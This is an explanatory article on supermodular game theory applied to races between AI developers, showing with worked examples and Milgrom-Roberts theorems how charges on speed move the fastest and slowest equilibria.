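# How policy shifts the fastest and slowest equilibria in supermodular games of AI development speed

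## Development speed as a game with several possible outcomes

A supermodular game of AI development speed is a mathematical model of a race between AI developers. Each developer chooses how fast to advance the capability of its systems, and the faster its rivals go, the more it gains from speeding up. Economists use games with this structure to study price competition, bank runs and the spread of new technologies. Such a game can have several possible outcomes even with the same players and payoffs, so an AI race could settle at a slow pace or a fast one. Theorems from 1990 describe how the slowest and fastest of these outcomes move when a policy changes the rewards for speed.

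Speed became a policy question in its own right during 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that included speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. Other policies act on speed less directly, by making it more expensive or less rewarding, and how far they slow a race depends on how developers respond to one another.

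### Speeds, payoffs and equilibria

In economics, a game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone does. Here the players are AI developers, and each chooses a development speed, the pace at which it advances AI capability, from 0 (slowest) to 1 (fastest). Economic models of the AI race define this scale differently. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) defines speed as the share of a developer's computing power that goes into capability research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), 0 is a pause and 1 is an all-out race. A developer's payoff is a single number that combines everything it cares about, including revenue, the cost of chips, and its own stake in avoiding a disaster.

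A developer's best response is the speed that is best for it given the other developers' speeds. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of speeds, one for each developer, in which each speed is a best response to the others. No developer can do better by changing its own speed alone, though they might all do better if they changed speeds together.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios does in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, going fast is the best response whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both players to go fast, even though both would rather go slow together. Axios reported a growing consensus that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. This is equally consistent with a race that has several equilibria, because at a fast equilibrium no developer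 gains by slowing down alone. But when its rivals are already slow, a developer in a prisoner's dilemma still speeds up, whereas a developer in a race that also has a slow equilibrium can do best by staying slow.

Recent models of the AI race have several equilibria when the danger is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speeds over time while safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds the safety level, both firms face the risk of a catastrophe that would end their profits. The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. When it is high, their pacing strategy is an equilibrium but all-out racing is not. In the range between, racing and pacing are both equilibria. In one numerical example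 from this middle range, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit flow by racing and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up, so it races. If the rival will instead pace once the two are level, the firm does best by slowing down.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a simpler calculation with the same pattern. Each of two developers is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe developers earn 59 each, and a safe developer with an unsafe rival earns only 5.4. If no disaster strikes, an unsafe developer earns 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one. If the probability of disaster is 0.7, an unsafe developer earns about 36.5 on average against a safe rival, which is less than the 59 it would earn by being safe. Against an unsafe rival it earns 20.4 on average, which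 is more than the 5.4 it would earn by being safe. Each developer therefore does best by copying the other, as it does at any probability between about 0.515 and 0.921.

### Complements and substitutes

The marginal return to speed is what a developer gains by going slightly faster if the others' speeds stay the same. Speeds are strategic complements when a rival's higher speed raises a developer's marginal return to speed, and strategic substitutes when it lowers that return. Complements are plausible if customers and investors desert whoever falls behind, while substitutes are plausible if a rival can get so far ahead that chasing it looks hopeless. Which description fits real developers is an empirical question. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to one lab's restraint depends on how the prize is structured.

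Complementarity is formally a condition called increasing differences, which means that the gain from raising one variable is at least as large when another variable is higher. For smooth payoffs, the condition holds if the cross-derivative of a developer's payoff with respect to its own speed and a rival's is never negative. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, require every player's payoff in a supermodular game to have increasing differences in its own and the others' actions. If an action has several parts, those parts must also complement one another, but this requirement does not apply when developers choose only their speed.

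Strategic complementarity does not determine whether a rival's speed helps or hurts a developer. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, use a separate term, spillover, for the effect of one player's action on the level of another's payoff. In the example below, a rival's speed hurts a developer (a negative spillover) and also makes it more worthwhile for that developer to hurry.

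### A race between two developers

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The payoff function follows *Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives 2007), where a player's payoff is its own effort multiplied by an S-shaped function of everyone else's effort, minus a cost.

Two developers, i and j, each choose a speed between 0 and 1. The payoff of developer i is

s_i(φ(s_j) − t) − s_i²/2 − 2s_j, where φ(s) = 3s² − 2s³.

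The first term is the reward for speed. Developer i earns φ(s_j) for each unit of its own speed, s_i, where s_j is the rival's speed. The function φ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, and equals 0.104 at a rival speed of 0.2, 0.5 at 0.5, and 0.896 at 0.8. A slow rival therefore gives developer i little reason to hurry. Competitive pressure grows fastest when the rival's speed is in the middle of the range and levels off near the top.

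A charge on speed is any policy that lowers the marginal return to speed by a fixed amount, t. The simplest example is a tax of t on each unit of speed. For now, t is zero.

Going fast also costs money, and the cost, s_i²/2, grows more than proportionally with speed. Raising speed from 0 to 0.5 costs 0.125, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 costs another 0.375.

The last term, 2s_j, is the harm that the rival's speed does to developer i through lost market position and exposure to a catastrophe the rival might cause. Developer i does not control s_j, so this term lowers its payoff without affecting its choice. Developer i's own speed likewise harms the rival by 2s_i. Gan describes a similar imbalance, in which a lab that speeds up keeps the benefit of an earlier arrival while much of the extra danger falls on its rivals.

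The developers' speeds are complements, meaning that a developer has more to gain from speeding up when its rival is faster. Moving from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers a developer's payoff by 0.079 if its rival's speed is 0.2, but raises it by 0.079 if its rival's speed is 0.8. The game is supermodular because the cross-derivative of the payoff, 6s_j(1 − s_j), is never negative for speeds between 0 and 1.

The best response takes one line of calculus. With the rival's speed given, developer i's marginal return to speed is

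φ(s_j) − t − s_i.

A developer gains by going slightly faster as long as the marginal return to speed is positive. That return falls steadily as s_i rises, so the payoff has a single peak where the return reaches zero, at s_i = φ(s_j) − t. If φ(s_j) − t is negative, the developer chooses 0, and if it is above 1, the developer chooses 1. With no charge, the best response is φ(s_j).

### Three equilibria

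At an equilibrium without a charge, each developer's speed equals φ of the other's, and the two speeds must be equal. If developer 1 were faster, developer 2 would face the faster rival. Because the best response increases with the rival's speed, developer 2 would then choose the higher speed, which is a contradiction. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, give the general result that if players are interchangeable, each chooses a single number, and the complementarity is strict, then all players choose the same number in every equilibrium.

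The argument holds only if each developer's best response increases with the other's speed. If the reward per unit of speed were 1 − φ(s_j), speeds would be substitutes, and it would be an equilibrium for one developer to run at full speed and the other at 0.

With equal speeds the equilibrium condition becomes s = 3s² − 2s³, which rearranges to

s(2s − 1)(s − 1) = 0.

The solutions are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the race can settle with both developers at the slowest speed, both at half speed, or both at full speed.

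Complementarity alone would not have produced three outcomes. If the reward per unit of speed were s_j/2, a developer would still speed up when its rival did, but only by half as much, and the only equilibrium would be 0. Cooper and John show that there can be several symmetric equilibria only if the best response has a slope of at least 1 somewhere, so that a developer matches a small increase by its rivals at least one for one. A slope above 1 at an equilibrium guarantees that there are others. In the running example, the slope at 0.5 is 1.5. On a graph of the best response against the rival's speed, equilibria lie where the curve meets the diagonal. The curve starts on the diagonal at 0, runs below it until 0.5, crosses it steeply there, and stays above it until the two meet again at 1.

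The payoffs at the three equilibria are far apart:

| Speed of both developers | Reward for speed | Cost of speed | Harm from the rival | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | −1 | −0.875 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |

Only the differences between these payoffs matter. A negative payoff does not mean a developer would rather close down, because closing down is not an option in this example.

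Both developers are best off at the slowest equilibrium and worst off at the fastest. Each extra unit of a rival's speed adds at most 1.5 to the value of a developer's own speed but always does 2 of harm, so a faster rival leaves the developer worse off. Milgrom and Roberts prove more generally that when each player loses from higher actions by the others, every player prefers a lower equilibrium to a higher one.

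That shared preference does not get the developers out of the fast equilibrium. If both are at speed 1 and one drops to 0 alone, its payoff falls from −1.5 to −2, because it gives up the reward for speed and still suffers the harm from its rival. The slow equilibrium is just as stable. A developer that jumps from 0 to 1 while its rival stays at 0 loses 0.5 and gets no reward, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the jump would raise its payoff.

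Now suppose a government introduces a small charge on speed. Each developer's best response to any given rival speed falls, or stays at 0 if it was already there. But the rival faces the charge too and adjusts its own speed. The race had three equilibria before the charge and, if the charge is small enough, has three afterwards. The race could be at the equilibrium at 0 before the charge and at the one near full speed after it, so a policy meant to discourage speed could be followed by a faster race. With three possible outcomes, knowing that best responses fall is not enough to predict whether the race will slow down.

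## The theorem on the fastest and slowest equilibria

The theorem avoids this problem by comparing the fastest equilibrium before a policy with the fastest one after it, and the slowest before with the slowest after. If the policy lowers every developer's marginal return to speed, neither the fastest nor the slowest equilibrium can become faster. This holds however many other equilibria the race has, and a government can rely on it without knowing which equilibrium the race is in. The theorem does not rule out a switch from the slowest equilibrium to the fastest.

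### The conditions and the conclusion

Milgrom and Roberts define a supermodular game by four conditions, which they label A1 to A4.

A1 requires each player's actions to form a complete lattice, which is an ordered set where every collection of actions has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound in the set. The speeds from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a complete lattice. So do combinations of quantities that a developer can raise independently, such as spending on chips and spending on researchers, each up to its own maximum. A fixed budget for the two together breaks the condition. The developer could put the whole budget into chips or into researchers, but any plan that spends at least as much on each as both of these plans do would exceed the budget, so the two plans have no upper bound in the set.

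A2 is a technical condition that ensures best responses exist. It requires each player's payoff to be bounded above, to vary continuously with the other players' actions, and not to drop suddenly at the limit of a rising or falling sequence of the player's own actions.

A3 and A4 are the standard complementarity requirements. A3 requires complementarity between the components of a player's own action, and A4 requires increasing differences between that action and the other players' actions. The running example meets all four assumptions.

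To study policy, Milgrom and Roberts add a parameter, τ, which can be anything that affects payoffs, such as a tax rate or the price of chips. Their condition A5 requires each player's payoff to have increasing differences in its own action and τ, so a higher τ never lowers any player's marginal return to a higher action. By the corollary to their Theorem 6, if A1 to A5 hold, the largest and smallest equilibria never fall as τ rises. A charge t on speed lowers the marginal return to speed, so τ corresponds to −t, and neither the fastest nor the slowest equilibrium rises with the charge.

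A5 applies to each player separately. The theorem therefore covers a charge on only one developer, because the other's marginal return stays the same. A licence fee that is equal at every speed changes nobody's marginal return, so it meets the condition in both directions and neither extreme equilibrium can move. But if a government taxes one developer's speed and subsidises another's, one marginal return falls while the other rises, and the theorem gives no prediction.

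The conditions are also stricter than necessary. Milgrom and Roberts point out that their proofs depend only on which of two actions has the higher payoff, so the conditions need only hold after a transformation of the payoffs that preserves those comparisons. One of their examples is a 1981 model by Reinganum in which firms race to be first to patent an innovation. The model is not supermodular as written, but taking logarithms of the payoffs makes it supermodular.

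Several people had proved parts of the result before 1990. Topkis introduced supermodular games in 1979. He showed that best responses rise with the other players' actions and that there is a largest and a smallest equilibrium, and he gave an algorithm for finding both. Lippman, Mamer and McCardle, in *Comparative statics in non-cooperative games via transfinitely iterated play* (1987), studied games in which best responses also rise with a parameter. By applying the best responses repeatedly, they showed how an equilibrium moves with the parameter. Milgrom and Roberts showed that the largest and smallest equilibria must rise with the parameter, and they allowed a player to have several best responses. Sobel independently proved a version in 1988 for games whose actions are lists of numbers.

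*Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities* (Vives, 1990) shows that games with strategic complements always have an equilibrium, even if payoffs have several peaks. The set of equilibria always has a smallest and a largest member, and in some games it is a complete lattice.

### The proof

The proof starts with a single developer's choice of speed. Topkis's monotonicity theorem implies that a developer's largest best response never falls when its rivals speed up. Suppose the developer's largest best response to a slow rival is 0.6. Against that rival, 0.6 gives at least as high a payoff as 0.4. Increasing differences imply that the gain from moving up from 0.4 to 0.6 is at least as large against a faster rival, so 0.6 is still at least as good as 0.4. If 0.4 is a best response to the faster rival, 0.6 must be one too, so the largest best response is at least 0.6.

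The same argument works if the charge falls while the rival's speed stays the same, because a lower charge also increases the gain from moving to a higher speed. Best responses therefore never fall when a government cuts the charge, and never rise when it increases the charge.

Actions with several parts need one more idea, because two plans can't always be ranked. For example, one could have more chips and the other more researchers. *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games* (Yildiz, 2010) gives a short proof for this case, which compares the two plans with a third that takes the higher amount of each part and a fourth that takes the lower amount of each.

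The next step is to find the fastest equilibrium. Let s be a profile of speeds, one for each developer, and let B(s) be the profile in which each developer plays its largest best response to s. One profile is at or below another if this is true of every developer's speed. By Topkis's theorem, B(s) never falls when s rises. Now collect all the profiles that satisfy

s ≤ B(s),

and call this collection P. In these profiles, no developer's speed exceeds its largest best response to the others. Every equilibrium belongs to P, since an equilibrium speed is a best response and cannot exceed the largest one. The profile with everyone at 0 belongs to P as well, so P is not empty.

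Condition A1 guarantees that P has a least upper bound, s*. This turns out to be an equilibrium:

- Any profile s in P is at or below s*, so s ≤ B(s) ≤ B(s*). That makes B(s*) an upper bound for P. Since s* is the least upper bound, s* ≤ B(s*).
- Applying B to both sides gives B(s*) ≤ B(B(s*)), so B(s*) belongs to P and cannot be above s*.

Together these give s* = B(s*), so every developer is playing a best response. No equilibrium is faster than s*, because P contains all the equilibria and s* is an upper bound for P.

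This is the argument behind Tarski's fixed-point theorem of 1955. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) states the theorem as follows. Every order-preserving function from a complete lattice to itself has a greatest and a least fixed point, where a fixed point is one that the function leaves unchanged.

A charge lowers B(s) or leaves it unchanged for every profile s, so any profile that satisfies s ≤ B(s) with the charge also satisfies it without the charge. The charge can therefore remove profiles from P but cannot add any. Removing profiles cannot raise the least upper bound of P, so the fastest equilibrium falls or stays where it is.

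In the running example, we need only consider profiles in which both developers have the same speed. Without a charge, P contains speed 0 and every speed from 0.5 to 1. With a charge of 0.048, it contains 0 and every speed from 0.6 to about 0.942. The charge lowers the fastest equilibrium, which is the top of the range. It also raises the middle equilibrium, which is the bottom of the range and is not covered by the theorem.

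The slowest equilibrium is the greatest lower bound of the set of profiles in which each developer's speed is at least its smallest best response to the others' speeds. A charge lowers these best responses, which can only add profiles to the set, so the greatest lower bound falls or stays the same.

### Several peaks and several equilibria

A more familiar way to predict the effect of a policy is to differentiate the equation for an equilibrium. This requires smooth payoffs, and it follows a single equilibrium through small changes. The proof above uses no derivatives. It also does not require concave payoffs, so a developer's payoff can have more than one peak.

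Concavity usually matters because, without it, a best response can jump. Suppose a developer can either use its existing data centres or build a much larger one, and each option has its own best speed. Once the rival is fast enough, the developer's best response jumps from the lower speed to the higher one. In games without complementarity, such a jump can leave no equilibrium, because the best-response curve may jump over the diagonal.

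With complements, the curve can only jump upwards. In a symmetric race like the running example, it starts on or above the diagonal at 0 and ends on or below it at 1. If it starts above, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, because it cannot jump down past it.

The theorem also does not require a unique equilibrium. When there are several, comparing "the equilibrium" before and after a policy has no clear meaning, so the proof compares one particular equilibrium under each policy, the least upper bound of P.

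### A small charge in the running example

Suppose a government introduces a charge of t = 0.048. Each developer's best response is now φ(s_j) − 0.048, or 0 if that is negative. One way to find the new fastest equilibrium is to start with both developers at full speed and apply the best response repeatedly:

1 → 0.952 → 0.945 → 0.943 → …

The sequence settles at about 0.942, which is the fastest equilibrium. It starts at full speed, which is at or above every equilibrium, and because best responses preserve order, it stays at or above every equilibrium after each round. The rounds are only a method of calculation and don't describe how developers adjust over time.

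In this example each round closes about two-thirds of the remaining gap, but other games can take far longer. Etessami and colleagues consider games in which each player chooses from a fixed list of levels. For two developers with 1,000 possible speeds each, the method could take up to 1,998 rounds. They also prove that finding the greatest or least equilibrium is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Even when nobody can calculate where these equilibria are, we can still use the theorem to predict which way they move.

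The fastest equilibrium falls by 0.058, which is more than the charge itself. The charge would slow each developer by 0.048 if its rival stayed at full speed. But the rival also slows down, which reduces the pressure on the developer and slows it a little further. Yildiz calls this a multiplier effect.

The slowest equilibrium does not move. A developer whose rival is at speed 0 already had no reason to speed up, and the charge makes speeding up even less attractive. Since speed cannot go below 0, both developers stay at 0.

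The theorem therefore gives a weak inequality, meaning that the extreme equilibria do not rise but may stay the same. The fastest equilibrium can also stay the same. Suppose each unit of speed were worth an extra 0.1 to both developers. The marginal return at full speed would still be positive with the charge, at 0.052, so full speed would be the fastest equilibrium both before and after the charge.

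Changing the policy or the available speeds gives further cases:

| Change to the running example | Slowest equilibrium (developer 1, developer 2) | Fastest equilibrium (developer 1, developer 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Charge of 0.048 on both | 0, 0 | 0.942, 0.942 |
| Charge of 0.048 on developer 1 only | 0, 0 | 0.952, 0.993 |
| 5% cut in the reward for speed | 0, 0 | 0.940, 0.940 |
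| Charge of 0.048 on both, with 0 and 1 the only speeds | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the charge falls on developer 1 alone, developer 2 also slows down slightly, because it faces a slower rival. The theorem guarantees that developer 2 will not speed up at the fastest equilibrium to exploit the charge on its rival, as it might if the developers' speeds were strategic substitutes.

The 5% cut multiplies φ(s_j) by 0.95 instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Yildiz analyses the same kind of change in a model of traders searching for partners, where the return to effort is proportional to the value of a match. A higher value raises the largest equilibrium and leaves the smallest at zero. In the AI race, the cut lowers the marginal return most for a developer with a fast rival and not at all for one whose rival is at 0, where φ is already zero. A5 allows this because it requires only that the cut not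 raise any marginal return.

In the last row, each developer can only pause or go at full speed. Even with the charge, going at full speed earns 0.452 more than pausing if the rival is at full speed and 0.548 less if the rival is paused, so neither equilibrium moves. The theorem still holds when a small charge has no effect on either extreme, as may happen if development comes in large, indivisible steps.

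### Limits on behaviour outside equilibrium

In an equilibrium, each developer is right about what the others will do, but in practice developers may not know one another's plans. Theorem 5 of Milgrom and Roberts shows that the fastest and slowest equilibria also bound a much wider range of behaviour than equilibrium play.

The argument works by repeatedly ruling out speeds that are never worth choosing. With the charge of 0.048, any speed above 0.952 is ruled out first, because the marginal return there is negative even if the rival goes at full speed, and a slower rival makes it lower still. A developer that knows this can expect its rival to stay at or below 0.952, so no speed above 0.945 is worth choosing either. The next round rules out everything above 0.943, and the limit is again 0.942.

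From below, the reasoning rules out nothing. A developer that expects its rival to stay at 0 will do the same.

Game theorists call a speed rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about a developer's rivals, where that belief assumes the rivals reason in the same way. In any supermodular game, all rationalizable actions lie between the smallest and the largest equilibrium. This holds even if a developer predicts its rival's speed incorrectly. In the running example, a developer that wrongly expects its rival to go at 0.5 will choose 0.452. That speed is not part of any equilibrium, but it lies between the slowest equilibrium speed, 0, and the fastest, 0.942.

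Correlated equilibria lie within the same limits. In a correlated equilibrium, players base their actions on signals, and each does best by following its own signal if the others follow theirs. For example, both developers might pause if an international summit ends in agreement and go at speed 0.942 if it does not. Each would do best by following this plan as long as the other did, even if the agreement had no legal force.

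The theorem limits how fast the developers can go in such an arrangement, but not how often they go fast. Suppose the fast outcome had a 20% chance before the charge, when the fast speed was 1, and has a 50% chance afterwards. The average speed then rises from 0.2 to about 0.47, even though the highest possible speed has fallen.

In a mixed equilibrium, at least one player chooses at random. The running example has no mixed equilibria, because the cost of speed gives each developer a single best speed against any mixture of rival speeds, but other races might. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019) shows that the extreme pure equilibria, in which no player randomises, also bound the mixed ones. A policy therefore moves the bounds on mixed equilibria in the same direction as the bounds on pure equilibria.

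Earlier work implied this for continuous payoffs, and Che and colleagues prove it without assuming continuity. Dropping that assumption could matter for a race where payoffs jump when one developer overtakes another. Che and colleagues also extend the analysis to perfect equilibria, which remain reasonable when players occasionally make mistakes.

These limits can be too wide to be useful, as Milgrom and Roberts warn. In some games the lowest and highest available actions are both equilibria, so this reasoning excludes no actions. The running example without a charge is such a game, since 0 and 1 are both equilibria. Any speed between them is a best response to some other speed between them, so a developer could justify any speed. With the charge, the range narrows only to speeds from 0 to 0.942.

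The theorem's limits are tightest when complementarity is too weak to create several equilibria. In the variant with a reward of s_j/2 per unit of speed and no charge, speeds above 0.5 are never worth choosing. Once those are ruled out, neither are speeds above 0.25, then 0.125, and so on down to the single equilibrium at 0. Milgrom and Roberts prove that whenever a supermodular game has a single pure equilibrium, this process of elimination leads every player to it. They find a single equilibrium in several standard models of price competition.

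### Which equilibrium the developers prefer

Theorem 7 of Milgrom and Roberts is the earlier result that all players prefer a lower equilibrium if each is worse off when the others raise their actions. Its proof takes two steps.

Each developer does at least as well at a slow equilibrium as at a fast one. If a developer's rivals dropped from their fast speeds to their slow ones while it stayed fast, it would be better off, because its rivals' speed harms it. Switching to its own slow speed would then leave it at least as well off, because that speed is a best response to slow rivals.

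With the charge of 0.048, each developer in the running example has a payoff of about −1.441 at the fastest equilibrium. If only its rival dropped to 0, the developer's payoff would rise to −0.489. If the developer then dropped to 0 as well, its payoff would be 0.

To apply the theorem, we need only check that a developer at top speed loses from a faster rival. At top speed, a developer gains the most from the extra reward that a faster rival brings, so if it loses there, it loses at every speed. The running example passes this check, because the harm from a faster rival always outweighs the extra reward.

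The charge even benefits the developers if the race stays at its fastest equilibrium. Each developer pays about 0.045, but its payoff rises from −1.5 to −1.441 because its rival does less harm. This benefit depends on the numbers in the example. Theorem 7 ranks the equilibria under a given policy and does not compare payoffs under different policies.

The theorem implies that developers will disagree about which equilibrium is best if some gain when their rivals speed up and others lose. Some might gain overall, for example, because they learn so much from their rivals' published work. Those developers would like the fastest equilibrium best and the slowest least, while the others would like the slowest best and the fastest least.

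Even the equilibrium that every player prefers may not be the best outcome available. Milgrom and Roberts show this for smooth games in which players benefit from one another's higher actions, and the same reasoning applies in reverse to a race. If the slowest equilibrium were above 0 and each developer lost from its rival's speed, both would gain by slowing down a little further together, but neither would do so alone. In the running example, the developers cannot slow down further because the slowest equilibrium is already at 0.

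"All players" in Theorem 7 means the developers. It excludes the public, who do not choose a speed but may gain from faster medical research or lose from a catastrophe. Without a charge, the two developers together are 3 worse off at the fast equilibrium, where their speeds add up to 2, than at the slow one. If each unit of speed brought the public a net benefit of more than 1.5, the fast equilibrium would be better overall, even though both developers would prefer the slow one. If speed harmed the public, the slow equilibrium would be better overall by more than 3.

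## Whether developers' speeds meet the theorem's conditions

The theorem applies only if speeds are strategic complements. They are under the payoff function in the running example, but they may not be in a model that starts from what developers are competing for. An arms race model meets the condition everywhere, while a recent model of frontier AI developers meets it only in part.

### An arms race with a single equilibrium

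Milgrom and Roberts apply their theory to two countries that each choose a level of arms, x. The payoff of country i is

b(x_i − x_j) − c(x_i),

where b is the benefit of its lead over country j, and c is the cost of its arms. The lead is negative for the country that is behind. In an AI race, x would be development speed and b the value of outpacing a rival.

The function b is concave, so each extra unit of lead is worth less than the one before. When country j adds arms, country i's lead shrinks, and another unit of arms becomes more valuable to country i. The cross-derivative of the payoff, −b″(x_i − x_j), is therefore never negative, so the game is supermodular. The cost function can have any smooth shape, because it depends only on a country's own arms.

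Despite the complementarity, this race has only one symmetric equilibrium if marginal cost rises with x. When both developers choose the same speed, the lead is zero, so the marginal benefit is b′(0) whatever that speed is. A rising marginal cost can equal b′(0) at only one speed. Milgrom and Roberts give this argument for a version with several periods. There are no asymmetric equilibria either. Vives and Vravosinos note that the fastest and slowest equilibria of a symmetric supermodular game are symmetric, so here they must be the same equilibrium, and no other can lie between them.

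Suppose that b(d) = d − d²/2 for a lead of d, and c(x) = x². The best response is then (1 + x_j)/3, which rises from a third to two-thirds as the rival's speed rises from 0 to 1. The only equilibrium is at 0.5. Charging both developers 0.048 per unit of speed moves it to 0.476, and because there is only one equilibrium, we can predict this change without knowing which equilibrium the race is in.

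In the running example, when both developers speed up together in a level race, the reward per unit of speed rises from 0 to 1, and over part of the range it rises faster than marginal cost. In the arms race, it stays at b′(0). The arms race could still have several equilibria if marginal cost fell over some range, for instance because a very large data centre made extra speed cheaper.

In the version with several periods, each country invests in arms, which accumulate and gradually wear out. Milgrom and Roberts point out that the game is supermodular if a country's action is its planned stock of arms at each date, but not if the action is its planned investment. Investing more today leaves a country better armed tomorrow, which makes tomorrow's investment less valuable, so the parts of an investment plan do not complement one another. This raises a further difficulty for AI, because development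 speed is like investment, while capability is like the stock of arms. In a race of this kind, a policy that made capability less rewarding at every date could not raise capability at any date in the fastest equilibrium. But developers might still go faster at some dates, perhaps after a slower start.

The arms race model also assumes that a side far behind gains the most from narrowing the gap, which is less plausible when developers compete for a dominant market position.

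### A prize, a stake and a shared danger

Gan models a contest for such a position. N developers are on their way from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research, and a higher share brings its arrival date forward. Developer i's payoff is

S × D_i × (B + Πp_i).

S is the probability that no developer causes a catastrophe, which depends on the hazard each adds. D_i is a discount factor that is higher the sooner developer i arrives. If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps a stake worth B, and one also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Developer i wins the prize with probability p_i.

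That chance depends on when the developer arrives relative to its rivals. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures the market advantage of arriving early. In an illustrative scenario, Gan sets κ to 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. This value is not estimated from market data.

Since the payoff is a product, it helps to take logarithms, as Milgrom and Roberts do with Reinganum's 1981 patent race. This leaves every best response unchanged and turns the product into a sum:

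ln S + ln D_i + ln(B + Πp_i).

The first term, ln S, is a sum with a separate part for each developer's speed, and ln D_i depends only on developer i's speed, so a rival's speed doesn't affect what developer i gains in either term by going faster. The shared danger therefore doesn't affect complementarity in this model. A faster rival makes a catastrophe more likely, but this cuts the payoff from every speed in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which speed is best. The same is true in Gan's variant where each developer counts all the hazard it adds.

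Only the prize term remains. A small head start raises developer i's chance of winning at a rate of κp(1 − p) per month, dropping the subscript on p. As a proportion of B + Πp, what the developer can expect if there is no catastrophe, that gain is worth

κΠp(1 − p) / (B + Πp).

A faster rival lowers p, so speeds are complements if this expression rises as p falls. Differentiating with respect to p shows that this happens when

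Πp² ≥ B(1 − 2p),

with no effect either way when the two sides are equal.

When a rival speeds up, a developer whose chance of winning is below one half faces two opposing effects. Each month of head start now adds fewer percentage points to its chance of winning, which discourages it from speeding up in response. But its expected payoff has also fallen, so it has less to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to risk going faster. The condition holds when the second effect is at least as strong as the first. If the developer's chance is above one half, both effects encourage more speed, so the condition always holds.

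In an even race, each of the N developers has a 1/N chance of winning, and the condition becomes Π/B ≥ N(N − 2). Two developers meet it with any prize. Three need a prize of at least 3 times the stake, four need 8 times and five need 15 times. Gan's baseline has three developers and a prize of exactly 3 times the stake, so it is on the boundary, where a small change in one developer's speed doesn't change the others' best responses.

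A race's speed is weak evidence of whether developers' speeds are complements. In Gan's calibration, adding a fourth developer while the prize stays at 3 times the stake raises the equilibrium research share from 50% to 95%, the most the model allows. Even so, when this four-developer race is nearly level, speeds are substitutes.

### When the race is uneven

The theorem requires complementarity at every combination of speeds, and the condition for it is harder to meet for a developer that has fallen behind. For a developer with a 0.2 chance of winning Gan's baseline prize (Π/B = 3), the left side of the condition is 0.12B and the right side is 0.6B, so the condition fails. If a rival speeds up, this developer does best to slow down.

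The same prize gives the following values for other chances of winning:

| Chance of winning the prize | Value of a month's head start, as % of expected payoff without a catastrophe | Effect of a slightly faster rival on the marginal return to speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.56 | Lowers it |
| 20% | 2.25 | Lowers it |
| 33⅓% | 2.50 | None |
| 50% | 2.25 | Raises it |
| 80% | 1.06 | Raises it |

A head start is most valuable to a developer with a one-third chance of winning, which is the chance each developer has when three are level. The other two have less reason to hurry if one pulls ahead, which lowers their chances below a third, or if it falls behind, which raises them above a third. This fits Gan's simulations of one developer's restraint, in which its rivals also slow down, but by less.

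With this prize, then, three developers can all meet the condition only when they are exactly level. Their chances add up to one, so any uneven race leaves at least one of them below a third. In general, a developer meets the condition if its chance of winning is at least

1 / (1 + √(1 + Π/B)).

A larger prize lowers this threshold, but slowly. With Gan's value of κ, a developer that arrives a year after two rivals that arrive together has a 17% chance of winning. The prize would have to be about 23 times the stake for that developer to meet the condition.

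The theorem may still be useful for a race in which developers stay nearly even. An analyst could apply it to a narrow range of speeds in which every developer's chance remains above the threshold, but would need a separate reason to think that no developer would do better outside that range. If a policy subtracts a tax from the payoff, the analyst would also have to check complementarity again, because the payoff would no longer be the pure product that makes the logarithm work.

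Gan's model leaves out revenue from customers during the race and fixes each developer's research share at the start. A developer that could watch its rivals and adjust might respond differently. Still, the model shows that a strong incentive to race is not enough to make speeds complements, even when developers share a danger.

### What a charge does when speeds are substitutes

When speeds are substitutes, a charge on one developer can speed up its rival. Suppose the reward per unit of speed in the running example were 1 − s_j/2, so that a faster rival made speed less rewarding. Without a charge, the only equilibrium has both developers at 0.667. A charge of 0.048 on developer 1 slows it to 0.603, but developer 2 speeds up to 0.699, offsetting half of developer 1's reduction.

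With two developers, the theorem can still predict the direction of this change. Vives and Vravosinos explain that reversing the scale for one player turns a two-player game of substitutes into a supermodular one. If "higher" means faster for developer 1 and slower for developer 2, their actions are complements. A charge on developer 1 then lowers both extreme equilibria on the new scale, so in each of them developer 1 is no faster than before and developer 2 is no slower.

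The theorem gives no such prediction for a charge on both developers, because on the new scale the charge lowers the marginal return to developer 1's action and raises the marginal return to developer 2's. Both developers slow to 0.635 in the numerical example, but that follows from the example's numbers and not from the theorem.

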